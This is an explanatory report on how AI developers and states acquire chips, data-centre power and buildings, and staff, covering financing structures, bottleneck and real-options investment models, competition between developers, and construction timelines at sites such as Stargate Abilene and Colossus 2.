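# How AI developers and states build up compute, data centres and specialist staff

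## The parts of an AI build-up and how they depend on each other

In an AI build-up, a company or state acquires the means to train and run large AI models. The three parts are AI chips, data-centre space with the electricity and cooling to run them, and specialist staff. The staff are researchers, chip and cluster engineers (a cluster is a group of chips that work on one job), data-centre operators, and the electricians and other skilled tradespeople who build the sites.

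Each part has its own lead time, the time from ordering or starting it to being able to use it, so parts ordered on the same day can arrive years apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and permits, reports in *AI data centers* that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has bought chip capacity 12 to 18 months ahead of use, according to its October 2026 stock-market filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Grid electricity can take much longer. One Virginia campus is expected to get its first 300 megawatts (MW) in early 2027, another 300 MW in 2030 and the rest between 2033 and 2035, according to CommercialSearch's *$3B Data Center Project Kicks Off in NoVa*.

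### Units

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, whether the user owns or rents them. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given set of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* bases the conversion on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the number format that Epoch believes most frontier training runs use:

H100-equivalents = total 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

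For example, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated in August that this Memphis data centre could perform 2.20 × 10²¹ such operations per second, or about 1.11 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures theoretical peak speed, so two sites with the same score can take different times to train the same model.

People often confuse two measures of a data centre's power. IT power is the electricity available to chips, storage and networking. Facility power is all the electricity the data centre draws, including cooling and losses. Multiplying IT power by 1.3 gives a workable estimate of facility power, since the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a total of 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. At that ratio, a site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power needs about 130 MW from its supply, and a 200 MW grid connection supports about 154 MW of IT power.

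This mix-up can make estimates that agree look different. Cleanview, a company that sells data on construction projects, attributes to Epoch a projected capacity of 2.2 GW for Stargate New Mexico, a campus for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the same campus at 1.75 GW. The first figure is 1.26 times the second, so it is probably facility power and the two estimates probably agree.

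### Present scale

At the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest operating site tracked by Epoch AI, by both power and compute. Amazon's New Carlisle campus was second by power but third by compute, probably because it uses Amazon's own Trainium chips and gets about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Stargate Abilene. Sites next to each other in the ranking could easily be in the wrong order, since Epoch expects only about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Kiplinger uses Epoch's projections to list the largest sites in 2030 as Stargate New Mexico (5.1 million H100-equivalents), Stargate Shackelford in Texas (4.6 million), Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin (4.5 million), Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana (4.1 million) and QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa (3.7 million). Stargate New Mexico would have about three and a half times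 the compute that Colossus 2 has now, but it had no working capacity in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Across the United States, Cleanview counted 58 GW of data centres under construction in November 2026 and 65 GW in operation, including those not used for AI.

| Site | Owner | Users | IT power (MW) | Compute (thousand H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475 |
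| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769 |

### Who supplies the parts

In that table, Meta is the only company that is both the sole owner and the sole user of a top-five site; the user lists come from Epoch AI. Usually, more companies are involved. An AI developer trains and sells models. A site developer, a separate business, finds land, secures permits and a power connection, and manages construction. Cloud companies rent out computing capacity, chip makers sell the processors, and lenders supply most of the money.

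Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic runs its models on chips and in buildings owned by separate companies. At a site called Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf set up project companies that borrowed $3.2 billion to construct the buildings, which they own. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents each building for an initial ten years once TeraWulf delivers it, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows up to $34.5 billion to buy racks of TPUs (Google's AI chips), which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits as more TPU systems go into use, backs $30 billion of that debt.

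Money is the plainest reason for this. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. It could not have bought the equipment outright, but it could promise years of lease payments, and lenders would advance cash against that promise. Broadcom's support made the loan cheaper. Lenders earn 5.75% interest on the largest supported portion and 8.5% on the unsupported portion, though Epoch points out that some of this gap exists because the supported lenders are also repaid first. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The evidence is good for this borrower, but it comes from a single company in a boom, whose revenue rose about fivefold in the months after most of the deals took shape.

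Plots with a large grid connection, permits and equipment on order are scarce, and worth far more to an AI developer than bare land. Other companies already hold such plots, and by dealing with several of them, Anthropic and Fluidstack could start five projects without waiting for one firm to prepare all the sites. Partners can also supply staff. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, they provide the real estate and power and operate the data centre, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a report by Fortune.

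Renting compute can leave a developer dependent on its competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic while developing rival models, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic flagged this as a risk in a draft prospectus. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, also competes with Anthropic and rents capacity to it. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Renting also doesn't always remove the risk of paying for idle chips, since under a take-or-pay contract the buyer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity.

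Utilities and governments control the remaining inputs. Utilities deliver grid power, and a developer that cannot wait for it may install gas turbines on site, which require permits. In June 2026 the US federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to explain or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Cleanview counts nine states where the governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause on data-centre building.

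### The bottleneck rule

Chips without power do nothing, and neither does a powered hall without chips. A Stanford course page describes compute as a chain of dependencies in which usable capacity grows only as fast as the weakest link. For a single site the rule is:

working capacity = u × min(P, H, C)

Here P is energised power, H is the capacity of the fitted halls and C is the capacity of the installed chips, all in megawatts of IT power. The utilisation rate u is the share of that capacity in use, and it depends on staff.

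Suppose a builder has power for 200 MW, halls for 150 MW and chips for 100 MW. The site can run 100 MW, before any allowance for utilisation. More power would not raise that figure, because the chips are the limit. Adding 50 MW of chips would raise it to 150 MW, at which point the halls become the limit.

The surplus ties up money until it is used. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks and $12 billion on buildings, land and utility works. At those rates, the 50 MW of empty but powered halls ties up about $600 million. The further 50 MW of power that has no hall ties up a smaller sum, which Epoch does not estimate separately. If the builder had instead bought 50 MW of chips with nowhere to install them, the idle equipment would have cost $1.3 billion.

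Idle chips also fall behind newer ones. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten. Dividing the first trend by the second implies that compute per megawatt doubles in about 23 months (1/7 − 1/10 = 1/23.3), though rounding in the two inputs allows anything from a year and a half to three years. Epoch also finds that the price of chips per watt has stayed almost flat, so a builder that waits about two years gets roughly twice the compute for the same money. An empty hall can still take the newer chips if its cooling and power supply suit them, so a builder that must have one ready before the other would rather have the hall ready first.

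Real sites also show this rule, though less neatly. In June 2026 a data centre in Muskogee, Oklahoma, had a finished building but no working capacity. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Muskogee OK* assumes that the cleared land beside it will hold substations or generators. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI saw more chillers, batteries and gas turbines arrive between October 2025 and January 2026, while its estimate of compute stayed at 278,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate then doubled by April and doubled again by June. The flat months may not reflect a shortage of chips, since the new cooling was still unfinished in January and satellite images do not show what is inside the halls.

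Power can also become the limit after a site has opened. In May 2026 the civil-rights organisation NAACP asked a court to shut down the turbines that supply SpaceXAI's Memphis sites. Cleanview reports that the company, then still called xAI, replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. As the defendant, the company had an interest in saying so, but if power (P) falls to nearly nothing, having more than a million H100-equivalents of chips makes no difference.

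The minimum in the formula is not quite a hard limit, because builders can rent equipment to cover a small shortfall. Epoch expects permanent cooling at Colossus 2 to reach about 1,390 MW, and thinks that mobile coolers could carry the site to 1,500 MW. Builders can't make up for a missing grid connection of several hundred megawatts unless they can build a power station.

Staff affect the rule in two places. Skilled tradespeople determine how soon P and H become available, and engineers and operators then influence u. The nearest public figure for u is Epoch AI's estimate that sites draw on average 60–80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. This is a rough proxy, since a chip draws power even when it is repeating work that a fault destroyed. In the example above, 60 to 80 MW would be in use. Moving from 60 to 80 MW would add as much as building the site a third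 larger, which would cost about $1.3 billion at Epoch's rates. It is uncertain how much of this gap better staff could close, as some maintenance is unavoidable. But the number of staff is small relative to the spending on compute. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees of all kinds at the end of September 2026 and had spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of that year, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

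### Order of the parts and size of the commitment

Discussions of build-ups often treat two separate decisions as one. The first is whether to acquire the parts in parallel or in stages. In a parallel build-up, the builder commits to several parts, or several rival methods, before knowing how any of them turns out. In a staged build-up, it commits to one part at a time and decides on the next after seeing the result. The second decision is whether to commit the total at once or in tranches, which are instalments of capacity or money that come at a set date or when a condition is met.

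A builder can combine these in any way. Take one that wants 400 MW of IT power, at a cost of about $15 billion:

| | Whole total at once | In tranches |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts together** | Orders power, halls and chips for all 400 MW in the same month | Orders power, halls and chips for 100 MW, and decides later about the next 100 MW |
| **Parts one after another** | Sets aside the full $15 billion, but orders halls only once power is certain, and chips only once the halls are nearly ready | Secures power for 100 MW, then halls, then chips, and begins again only if the first 100 MW pays |

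Anthropic's deals include five building projects under way in parallel, alongside chip purchases, according to Epoch AI. Lenders put up the construction money before work began, while the chip money is released in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. This limits how much the lenders have at stake at any moment, but it doesn't let either side reconsider, because the lenders have already committed the full $34.5 billion and Anthropic has committed to the lease. A 90-day exit clause like the one in the SpaceX contract makes it far easier to back out, even though the headline sum is just as large.

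A company can build a single site in stages under a much larger contract. Ground clearing began in April 2026 at a West Virginia campus owned by Nscale, a cloud company, but when Cleanview examined the campus afterwards, no data-centre building or generator was under construction yet. According to Cleanview, Nscale started work in October on 720 MW of capacity for Anthropic at its Monarch campus in the state. Tom's Hardware's summary of Anthropic's filing lists a contract with Nscale worth up to $44.6 billion, which Nscale bills only as it delivers capacity.

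Both decisions are hard because AI developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), a developer that buys too much erodes its margins, and one that buys too little loses customers to its rivals. Waiting has an option value, which is the value of being able to decide later with more information. It also has a cost of delay, which is the value lost when capacity starts work later than it could have.

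## Why build in parallel or in stages

A small example shows how to weigh option value against the cost of delay. A developer runs a 1 GW block of data centres and is deciding whether to add a second. The second block costs $50 billion. It will be worth $80 billion if demand turns out high (probability 0.6) and $20 billion if demand turns out low (probability 0.4). Committing now is worth $6 billion on average:

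0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 − 50 = 6

Alternatively, the developer can wait a year and build only if demand is high. Building then yields $30 billion minus D, where D is the cost of delay in billions of dollars:

value of waiting = 0.6 × (30 − D)

If delay cost nothing, waiting would be worth $18 billion, which is $12 billion more than committing now. This $12 billion is the option value, and it comes entirely from avoiding a 0.4 chance of losing $30 billion. Delay costs the developer 0.6 × D on average, so waiting is better only if D is below $20 billion. That threshold depends heavily on the probability of high demand, and would fall to $7.5 billion if the probability were 0.8.

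In practice demand never settles for good, and a developer can go on waiting. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied a project that a firm can start at any moment but cannot undo, while its value and cost both move at random. They found that a firm may do best to hold off until the project is worth about twice what it costs. If the cost I is fixed, the firm should build once the value V reaches this level:

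V = I × β ÷ (β − 1)

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the interest rate, σ is the yearly volatility of the project's value, and δ is the income the firm gives up by waiting a year, as a share of that value. With r and δ at 4% and σ at 20%, β is 2, so the developer should wait until a block that costs $50 billion to build is worth $100 billion. If δ is 40%, waiting loses far more income, and the developer should build once the block is worth about $53 billion. But demand for AI is probably much less steady than 20% volatility implies. If σ is 60% and δ is still 40%, the threshold rises to about $74 billion, which restores part of the case for waiting.

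### What a month of delay costs

*AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) relays an October 2026 estimate of D for a real site from The Information, a technology news outlet. The site is a Louisiana campus that the developer Hut 8 is building for Anthropic, with 245 MW of usable compute and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027. Based on investors' and analysts' estimates, opening one month early could bring in an extra $1.3 billion or more. Christian Okoye of the firm Occam Edge estimated that Anthropic might pay about $200 million a month to lease the chips. The difference is $1.1 billion a month, which scales to about $54 billion a year for 1 GW, far above the $20 billion threshold in the example.

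The estimate assumes that all the capacity is used for inference, or running finished models for customers. But Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training models in 2026 as on inference, according to Parekh. If a third of the site served customers, it would bring in about $430 million a month, or $230 million after leases. That is $11 billion a year per gigawatt, which is below the threshold. To break even, about 47% of the site would have to serve customers. Training also has value, but its returns come later and are less certain.

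The Louisiana figure also can't apply to all of Anthropic's capacity. It implies revenue of about $64 billion a year per gigawatt. Parekh reports that Anthropic projects revenue of $190–200 billion for 2028, when the newsletter Measured AI expects it to have more than 15 GW. That is about $13 billion per gigawatt, a fifth as much. The Louisiana figure is best read as the value of a little extra capacity during a shortage.

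A delay also costs the developer less if revenue is postponed rather than lost. Suppose the block in the example opens a year late and then earns the same income for the same number of years. The developer gets the $30 billion gain a year later, which costs it $2.7 billion at a 10% discount rate. D gets near $54 billion only if the missed income is never recovered.

Whether the income is lost depends partly on whether the developer already has the chips. If it does, and the building is a year late, the chips lose a year of useful life. If it hasn't ordered them yet, it can buy newer ones, and at the trend described earlier the same money buys about 40% more compute after a year. A delay therefore costs the developer much less if it comes before the chip order.

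### Buying information in stages

The developer can also start without committing the full $50 billion. Suppose it spends $10 billion in the first year on land, power and foundations, and then stops if demand is low, recovering nothing. This is worth:

0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 10 = 14

Building in stages beats committing everything now, and it beats waiting if D is above $6.7 billion. If the first instalment costs F, starting beats waiting when D is greater than two-thirds of F. This holds for F up to $30 billion, beyond which the developer would rather finish the block than abandon it. A developer loses this advantage if it signs a contract that binds it to the whole total on the first day, even if it pays in instalments.

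Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out when to keep paying for a project with many stages. In their main model the stages come in a fixed order, money spent is gone, and the project pays nothing until it is complete. The funder can quit at any point. The final benefit follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each stage narrows the uncertainty in proportion to the fall in the expected remaining cost, C. The funder should continue if and only if:

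C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ] = σ × φ(μ/σ) ÷ [1 − Φ(μ/σ)]

Y is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and E[Y | Y ≥ μ] is its average over the cases where it is at least μ. The symbols φ and Φ stand for the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For a project with $10 billion left to spend, the formula gives these cut-offs:

| Uncertainty about the benefit, σ ($bn) | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue ($bn) |
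|---|---|
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 12.5 | 0 |
| 20 | −10.4 |

A funder that could decide only once would need an expected benefit of at least $10 billion in every row. Being able to quit lowers this minimum, and greater uncertainty lowers it further. In the last row, the funder expects a loss if it finishes, but it pays for the next stage because the news might be very good and it can stop if the news is bad.

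Roberts and Weitzman also considered projects whose stages can come in any order. The funder should begin with the stages that give the most information per dollar, so that it spends as little as possible before learning whether to continue. Their example is a new aircraft, where wind-tunnel tests on small models remove much of the uncertainty for little money. Similarly, a grid study or a soil survey can rule out a data-centre site before construction begins. But these tests give no information about demand. The best evidence on demand comes from selling the output of working capacity, which already requires power, halls and chips.

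Building in tranches suits a large AI campus even better than it suits the project in this model, because the first hall can earn money while the rest is under construction, and those sales give the developer information about demand. The exact cut-offs are unreliable for a campus, though, because the formula leaves out the cost of delay and competitors, and assumes that beliefs change gradually. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, to more than $65 billion, according to Parekh, and growth like that can overturn a forecast within months.

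### Trying rival methods at once

The stages above all belong to a single method, but a builder that doesn't know which of several methods will work can also try them in parallel. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel efforts make most sense when the technical advance is large, when it is unclear which alternative is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the full system. The builder pays for several prototypes, compares them, and funds the full version of the best one.

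Suppose a state has three possible designs for an AI chip. Each costs $1 billion to test and has an independent 50% chance of working. One working design is worth $10 billion, and further ones add nothing. A test takes a year, and each year of delay costs d billion dollars.

| Plan | Average value ($bn) | Best when d is |
|---|---|---|
| Test one at a time until one works | 7 − 0.5d | below 1.3 |
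| Test two, then the third if both fail | 6.5 − 0.125d | between 1.3 and 6 |
| Test all three at once | 5.75 | above 6 |

Testing everything at once is the best plan only if saving a year is worth more than half the prize. The mixed plan is best over a wide range of values. Similarly, Scherer (2011) found in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that combining parallel and successive attempts gave higher profits, though sometimes only slightly. He also found that a builder should back more approaches when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. Wartime urgency can justify the most expensive plan, as when the Manhattan Project pursued five production methods.

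This argument applies to choices within one part of an AI build-up, such as which chip design to use or which site developer to hire. Duplicates are often less wasteful than in the example, because a second site that succeeds can also earn revenue. The argument does not apply to ordering power, halls and chips together, because a site needs all three and they are not alternatives to each other. Having several chip suppliers, for example, does not protect a project against a late substation.

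Ordering parts in parallel lets their lead times overlap. Suppose power takes 36 months, halls take 20 and chips take 15. If the builder waits for each part before ordering the next, the site opens after 71 months. If it orders everything on the first day, the site opens after 36 months, but the halls stand empty for 16 months and the chips sit idle for 21. It can instead order the halls in month 16 and the chips in month 21. The site still opens in month 36, and the builder has 21 more months to decide on the chips, its most expensive purchase. The risk is that the power comes late, or that chip suppliers have sold out by month 21.

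### When building takes years

Long lead times also affect whether to start at all. In 1987, Majd and Pindyck modelled a firm that can spend only up to a maximum rate each year, earns nothing until the project is complete, and can pause whenever the outlook worsens and resume later at no cost. They concluded that greater uncertainty should make firms much more reluctant to spend, and that simply comparing expected benefits and costs could lead to heavy overinvestment.

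This conclusion turned out to be too strong. Milne and Whalley (2000), in *'Time to build, option value and investment decisions'*, found that the model lacked a condition that the best policy must satisfy. After correcting it, they showed that uncertainty raises the threshold for investment by less when building takes a long time than when it is instantaneous. Milne explained in an earlier working paper that the option to delay the start gives the firm a reason to wait, but the option to suspend work gives it a reason to begin. Simply comparing benefits and costs is therefore sometimes a fair guide.

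The limit on yearly spending is realistic for data centres, since crews and equipment can arrive only so fast, but the assumption that a builder can pause at no cost is not. A builder that stops may lose its electricians to another site and its place in the queue for transformers, and it may still owe payments under a take-or-pay contract.

Bar-Ilan and Strange extended the argument in 1996 with a model in which construction takes a fixed time and the firm can abandon the project. They found that uncertainty can make a firm invest sooner. Suppose demand might surge in two years. A developer that could build a data centre in a day could wait for the surge and miss almost nothing, but one that needs two years to build would miss the surge's first two years. Greater uncertainty makes a very large surge more likely, so a developer that isn't ready stands to lose more. It also makes a slump more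 likely, but the right to abandon the project limits the resulting loss. As *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* points out, the construction period gives the investor time to abandon the project.

Maoz (2008) later found limits to this effect in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, after modifying the model so that he could solve it exactly. In this version, uncertainty always reduced investment when lead times were short, but when they were long, investment rose with uncertainty up to a point and then fell. Longer lead times widened the range of uncertainty over which investment rose.

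*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) numerically models a firm, like an electric utility, that must meet uncertain demand and pays a penalty for both shortages and idle capacity. When plants took one year to build, greater uncertainty made the firm invest later and build bigger. When plants took eight years, uncertainty had much less influence, and for plausible values it made the firm invest slightly earlier and build smaller.

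AI build-ups have lead times across this whole range. Chips are bought 12 to 18 months ahead, close to the one-year case, where waiting for information is worthwhile. Grid connections can take most of a decade, a lead time at which waiting gains little. This suggests that a builder should commit early to power and late to chips. The evidence is only suggestive, because the utility in the model has capacity that lasts forever and can't raise its prices when supply is short. An AI developer can charge more or ration its service, and its chips age quickly.

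Bar-Ilan and colleagues also proved that the firm's next order should depend only on its committed capacity, meaning everything it has installed or under construction. A new order can't arrive before the earlier ones do, so it makes no difference which of them are already running. Under this rule, Anthropic should judge its next contract against the roughly 15 GW it has agreed to rent or lease, even though Measured AI expects only about 5 GW of that to be available in 2026.

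### The price of building faster

Building faster raises the cost of each block, because the developer pays overtime, outbids others for scarce equipment, and trains new crews while they work. Economists call these extra costs adjustment costs, and this section has left them out so far. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI investment could affect the whole economy, applies them to compute as well as to other kinds of capital.

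A simple version of such a cost is:

cost of adding x GW in a year = p × x × (1 + a × x/K)

Here p is the normal price per gigawatt, K is the capacity already in place, and a sets how steeply the cost rises with speed. With a price of $50 billion, 4 GW in place and, for illustration, a = 0.2, adding 2 GW in one year costs $110 billion. Adding 1 GW in each of two years costs $52.5 billion and then $52 billion, or $104.5 billion in total. The faster plan is therefore worth choosing only if having the second gigawatt a year sooner is worth more than the extra $5.5 billion. Adjustment costs thus favour building in steady stages even when the developer is certain about demand.

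Users of *GATE* can change the strength of these frictions. They can also include uncertainty about AI progress, which Epoch expects to reduce investment, in line with the usual argument for waiting. But the model calculates the best investment path for a single planner acting for society. Competing firms may pay more for speed than this planner would, because they bid against each other for the same turbines and electricians.

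### Rivals

Competition raises D for each developer, because customers who can't get capacity from one company may sign with another and stay there. The first company then loses that revenue instead of receiving it later. But the same reasoning can lead every developer to build too much.

Suppose two developers each face the choice in the opening example. If both wait, delay costs each of them only $3 billion, because customers have nowhere else to go. If one builds and the other waits, the builder takes customers and the other's cost of delay rises to $25 billion. Whatever the waiting developer loses in expected value, the builder gains. Their average gains are:

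| | Developer B waits | Developer B builds now |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A waits** | A: $16.2bn, B: $16.2bn | A: $3bn, B: $19.2bn |
| **Developer A builds now** | A: $19.2bn, B: $3bn | A: $6bn, B: $6bn |

Each developer earns more by building now, whatever the other does. Yet when both build now, each earns $6 billion, compared with $16.2 billion if both had waited. Most of the money each developer fears losing by waiting would go to its rival, so the industry as a whole would not lose it. The table is also based on the favourable assumption that, when demand is high, there is enough for both blocks. When demand is low, each developer loses $30 billion.

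*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* reaches a similar conclusion about competing research firms. Some duplication is useful because it makes success more likely, but competition can bring in so many firms that they duplicate more work than society needs. The parallel with data centres is imperfect because a second data centre is useful as long as it has customers, whereas a second discovery of the same thing adds little when the first can serve everyone. Spare capacity may also benefit customers by lowering prices, even when the builders lose money.

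Bar-Ilan and colleagues note that in a competitive market the relevant total is the committed capacity of the whole industry. A developer that counts only the data centres now running will underestimate future supply. If its rivals make the same mistake, they will all order capacity to fill the same shortage.

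## Sites, power and buildings

A builder that wants to commit early to power and late to chips needs to know how long each step takes at a real site. The best-documented site is a campus in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* date its progress from satellite images and company statements. Three other sources cover lead times for power, which vary more from place to place. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to power a data centre across the US. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models the growth of electricity supply. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes developers that build private power stations to avoid waiting for the grid.

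### Steps and lead times

| Step | Recent lead time | Can overlap with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the land | About 3 months at Abilene | Permits, equipment orders | Epoch AI, Cleanview |
| Get permits | 6 days for Abilene's gas plant; years for a major pollution permit in New Jersey | Land clearing, equipment orders | Cleanview |
| Connect to the grid | 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state | All building work | Newkirk and colleagues |
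| Or install small gas turbines | 13 months for 360 MW at Abilene | All building work | Cleanview |
| Or install solar panels and batteries | 2 years | All building work | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Or install large gas turbines | 5 to 7 years | All building work | Crosier and colleagues |
| Build a substation | Several years if transformers are on back order | Shell, cooling, fit-out | Newkirk and colleagues |
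| Put up the shell | About 3 months for Abilene's first building | All power work | Cleanview |
| Install cooling | Up to 6 months after the shell | Fit-out, power work | Epoch AI |
| Fit out the halls | About 9 months after the shell | Cooling, first chip deliveries | Epoch AI |
| Install and test chips | About 3 months for 50,000 chips | End of fit-out | Epoch AI |

The first building at Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to full operation. Most construction steps happened in sequence, while work on the power supply went on at the same time. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks in June 2025, before fit-out was due to finish in September.

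Only the final test of a whole cluster has to wait for everything else, because it needs power, cooling and chips together. In Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, IREN, a former bitcoin miner that now builds data centres and rents out their chips, called this last stage the most complex part of the job. Workers rack the chips, pull miles of fibre, and connect and test entire clusters, which drone photographs don't show.

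Overlapping the steps is risky when a permit is missing. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius and its development partner secured 400 MW of ship engines for a data centre that will serve Microsoft. According to Cleanview, however, they have repeatedly failed to get even a minor pollution permit. In March 2026, New Mexico's land office blocked the pipeline that was to supply gas to 2.45 GW of fuel cells at Stargate New Mexico.

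High demand has not shortened the wait for power. The three main makers of large turbines lost money when a gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s, and have chosen to raise prices more than output. Crosier and colleagues add that each new power station lowers the price paid to its owner's other stations, so an owner may stop building while demand is still growing. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington DC, raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by about 2 GW, but its July 2026 auction attracted only about 0.5 GW of new supply for that year.

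### Abilene, building by building

Land clearing at Abilene began at the end of May 2024. The campus has eight buildings, each with 103 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI estimates that they came into operation on these dates:

| Date | Buildings working | IT power (MW) | Compute (thousand H100-equivalents) | Total cost ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 | 127 | 3.9 |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 | 255 | 7.8 |
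| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 | 509 | 15.6 |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 | 764 | 23.4 |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 | 1,019 | 31.2 |

The September 2026 row is the most reliable, because Oracle told investors that day that it had delivered six buildings and 618 MW. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch assumes that Building 8 took seven months from a similar stage of construction, as Building 3 did, so the November row could easily be wrong by a month or two.

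The costs are also estimates. Every row works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt, Epoch's general rate, so the figures would not reveal an overrun, and there may well have been one. Cleanview reports that Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres, including gas plants but not chips, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, compared with a typical $9–11 billion for an empty building with power. Epoch's rate includes $12 billion for everything except servers and networks. If Crusoe's figure refers to IT power, it adds about $6 billion to the total for Abilene.

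Crusoe built the first two buildings in about 12 months from the start of vertical construction, the fastest Cleanview has measured. But the site had had a 200 MW substation since 2022, and an expansion in 2024 made it large enough to power both buildings. The rest of the campus needed a new 1 GW substation, which was still unfinished when the first building opened.

Work on buildings 3 and 4 began in March 2025, and Crusoe planned to finish in March 2026. Epoch estimates that they opened in May, while Cleanview cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that they were still not online in June. Cleanview also cites reporting by The Information that faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during the first winter.

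Opening the campus in stages still gave OpenAI computing time it would not have had if Crusoe had handed over all eight buildings at the end. Based on Epoch's dates, the early buildings had together done as much work by November 2026 as the full campus could do in 4.7 months, assuming no outages.

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW of facility power. It dropped the plan in March 2026 and chose to put the capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Microsoft then agreed with Crusoe to take the adjacent 900 MW, and in October Crusoe began a 450 MW building there for Microsoft. OpenAI could therefore drop the second phase without stranding the first, and Crusoe quickly found another customer for a scarce plot. Any cost to OpenAI of dropping the expansion is not public.

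Work on Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic began at about the same time as work on the Abilene campus, which has private power stations. New Carlisle used grid power, and Cleanview estimates that it passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. This doesn't prove that grid power is generally faster, since Amazon had chosen a place where the utility could supply it in time.

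### Power first, buildings first, or small sites first

IREN looks for land and power before it has customers. It told investors in November 2026 that it had secured more than 5 GW of power on three continents and had more than 35 GW in earlier stages of development, some of which would never get a grid connection. Only 0.1 GW was in operation. Land and a grid agreement cost little compared with chips, so this strategy gives IREN the option to build on many sites for relatively little money. IREN says it does not have to develop every site at once.

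IREN's evidence for the speed of this approach is one data centre, Horizon 1, which took about 14 months from the first groundworks to a cluster that Nvidia had validated. IREN compares this with the property firm JLL's average of 18 months for a 50 MW building alone. The comparison favours IREN because it sets one of the company's own projects against a global average and excludes the wait for power. Projects with secured power can also still be delayed. IREN now expects its current 0.3 GW expansion to reach full revenue in early 2027, and blames the delay on design changes by customers and late suppliers.

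At its Memphis sites, by contrast, SpaceX starts buildings well before it has decided how to power them, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. At Colossus 2, land clearing began in February 2025 next to an existing building. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 239 MW of IT power by October 2025, 490 MW by April 2026 and 946 MW by June 2026, when the cost had reached $35.8 billion. It expects a third building to bring the site to 1,531 MW and its cost to $58 billion in February 2027.

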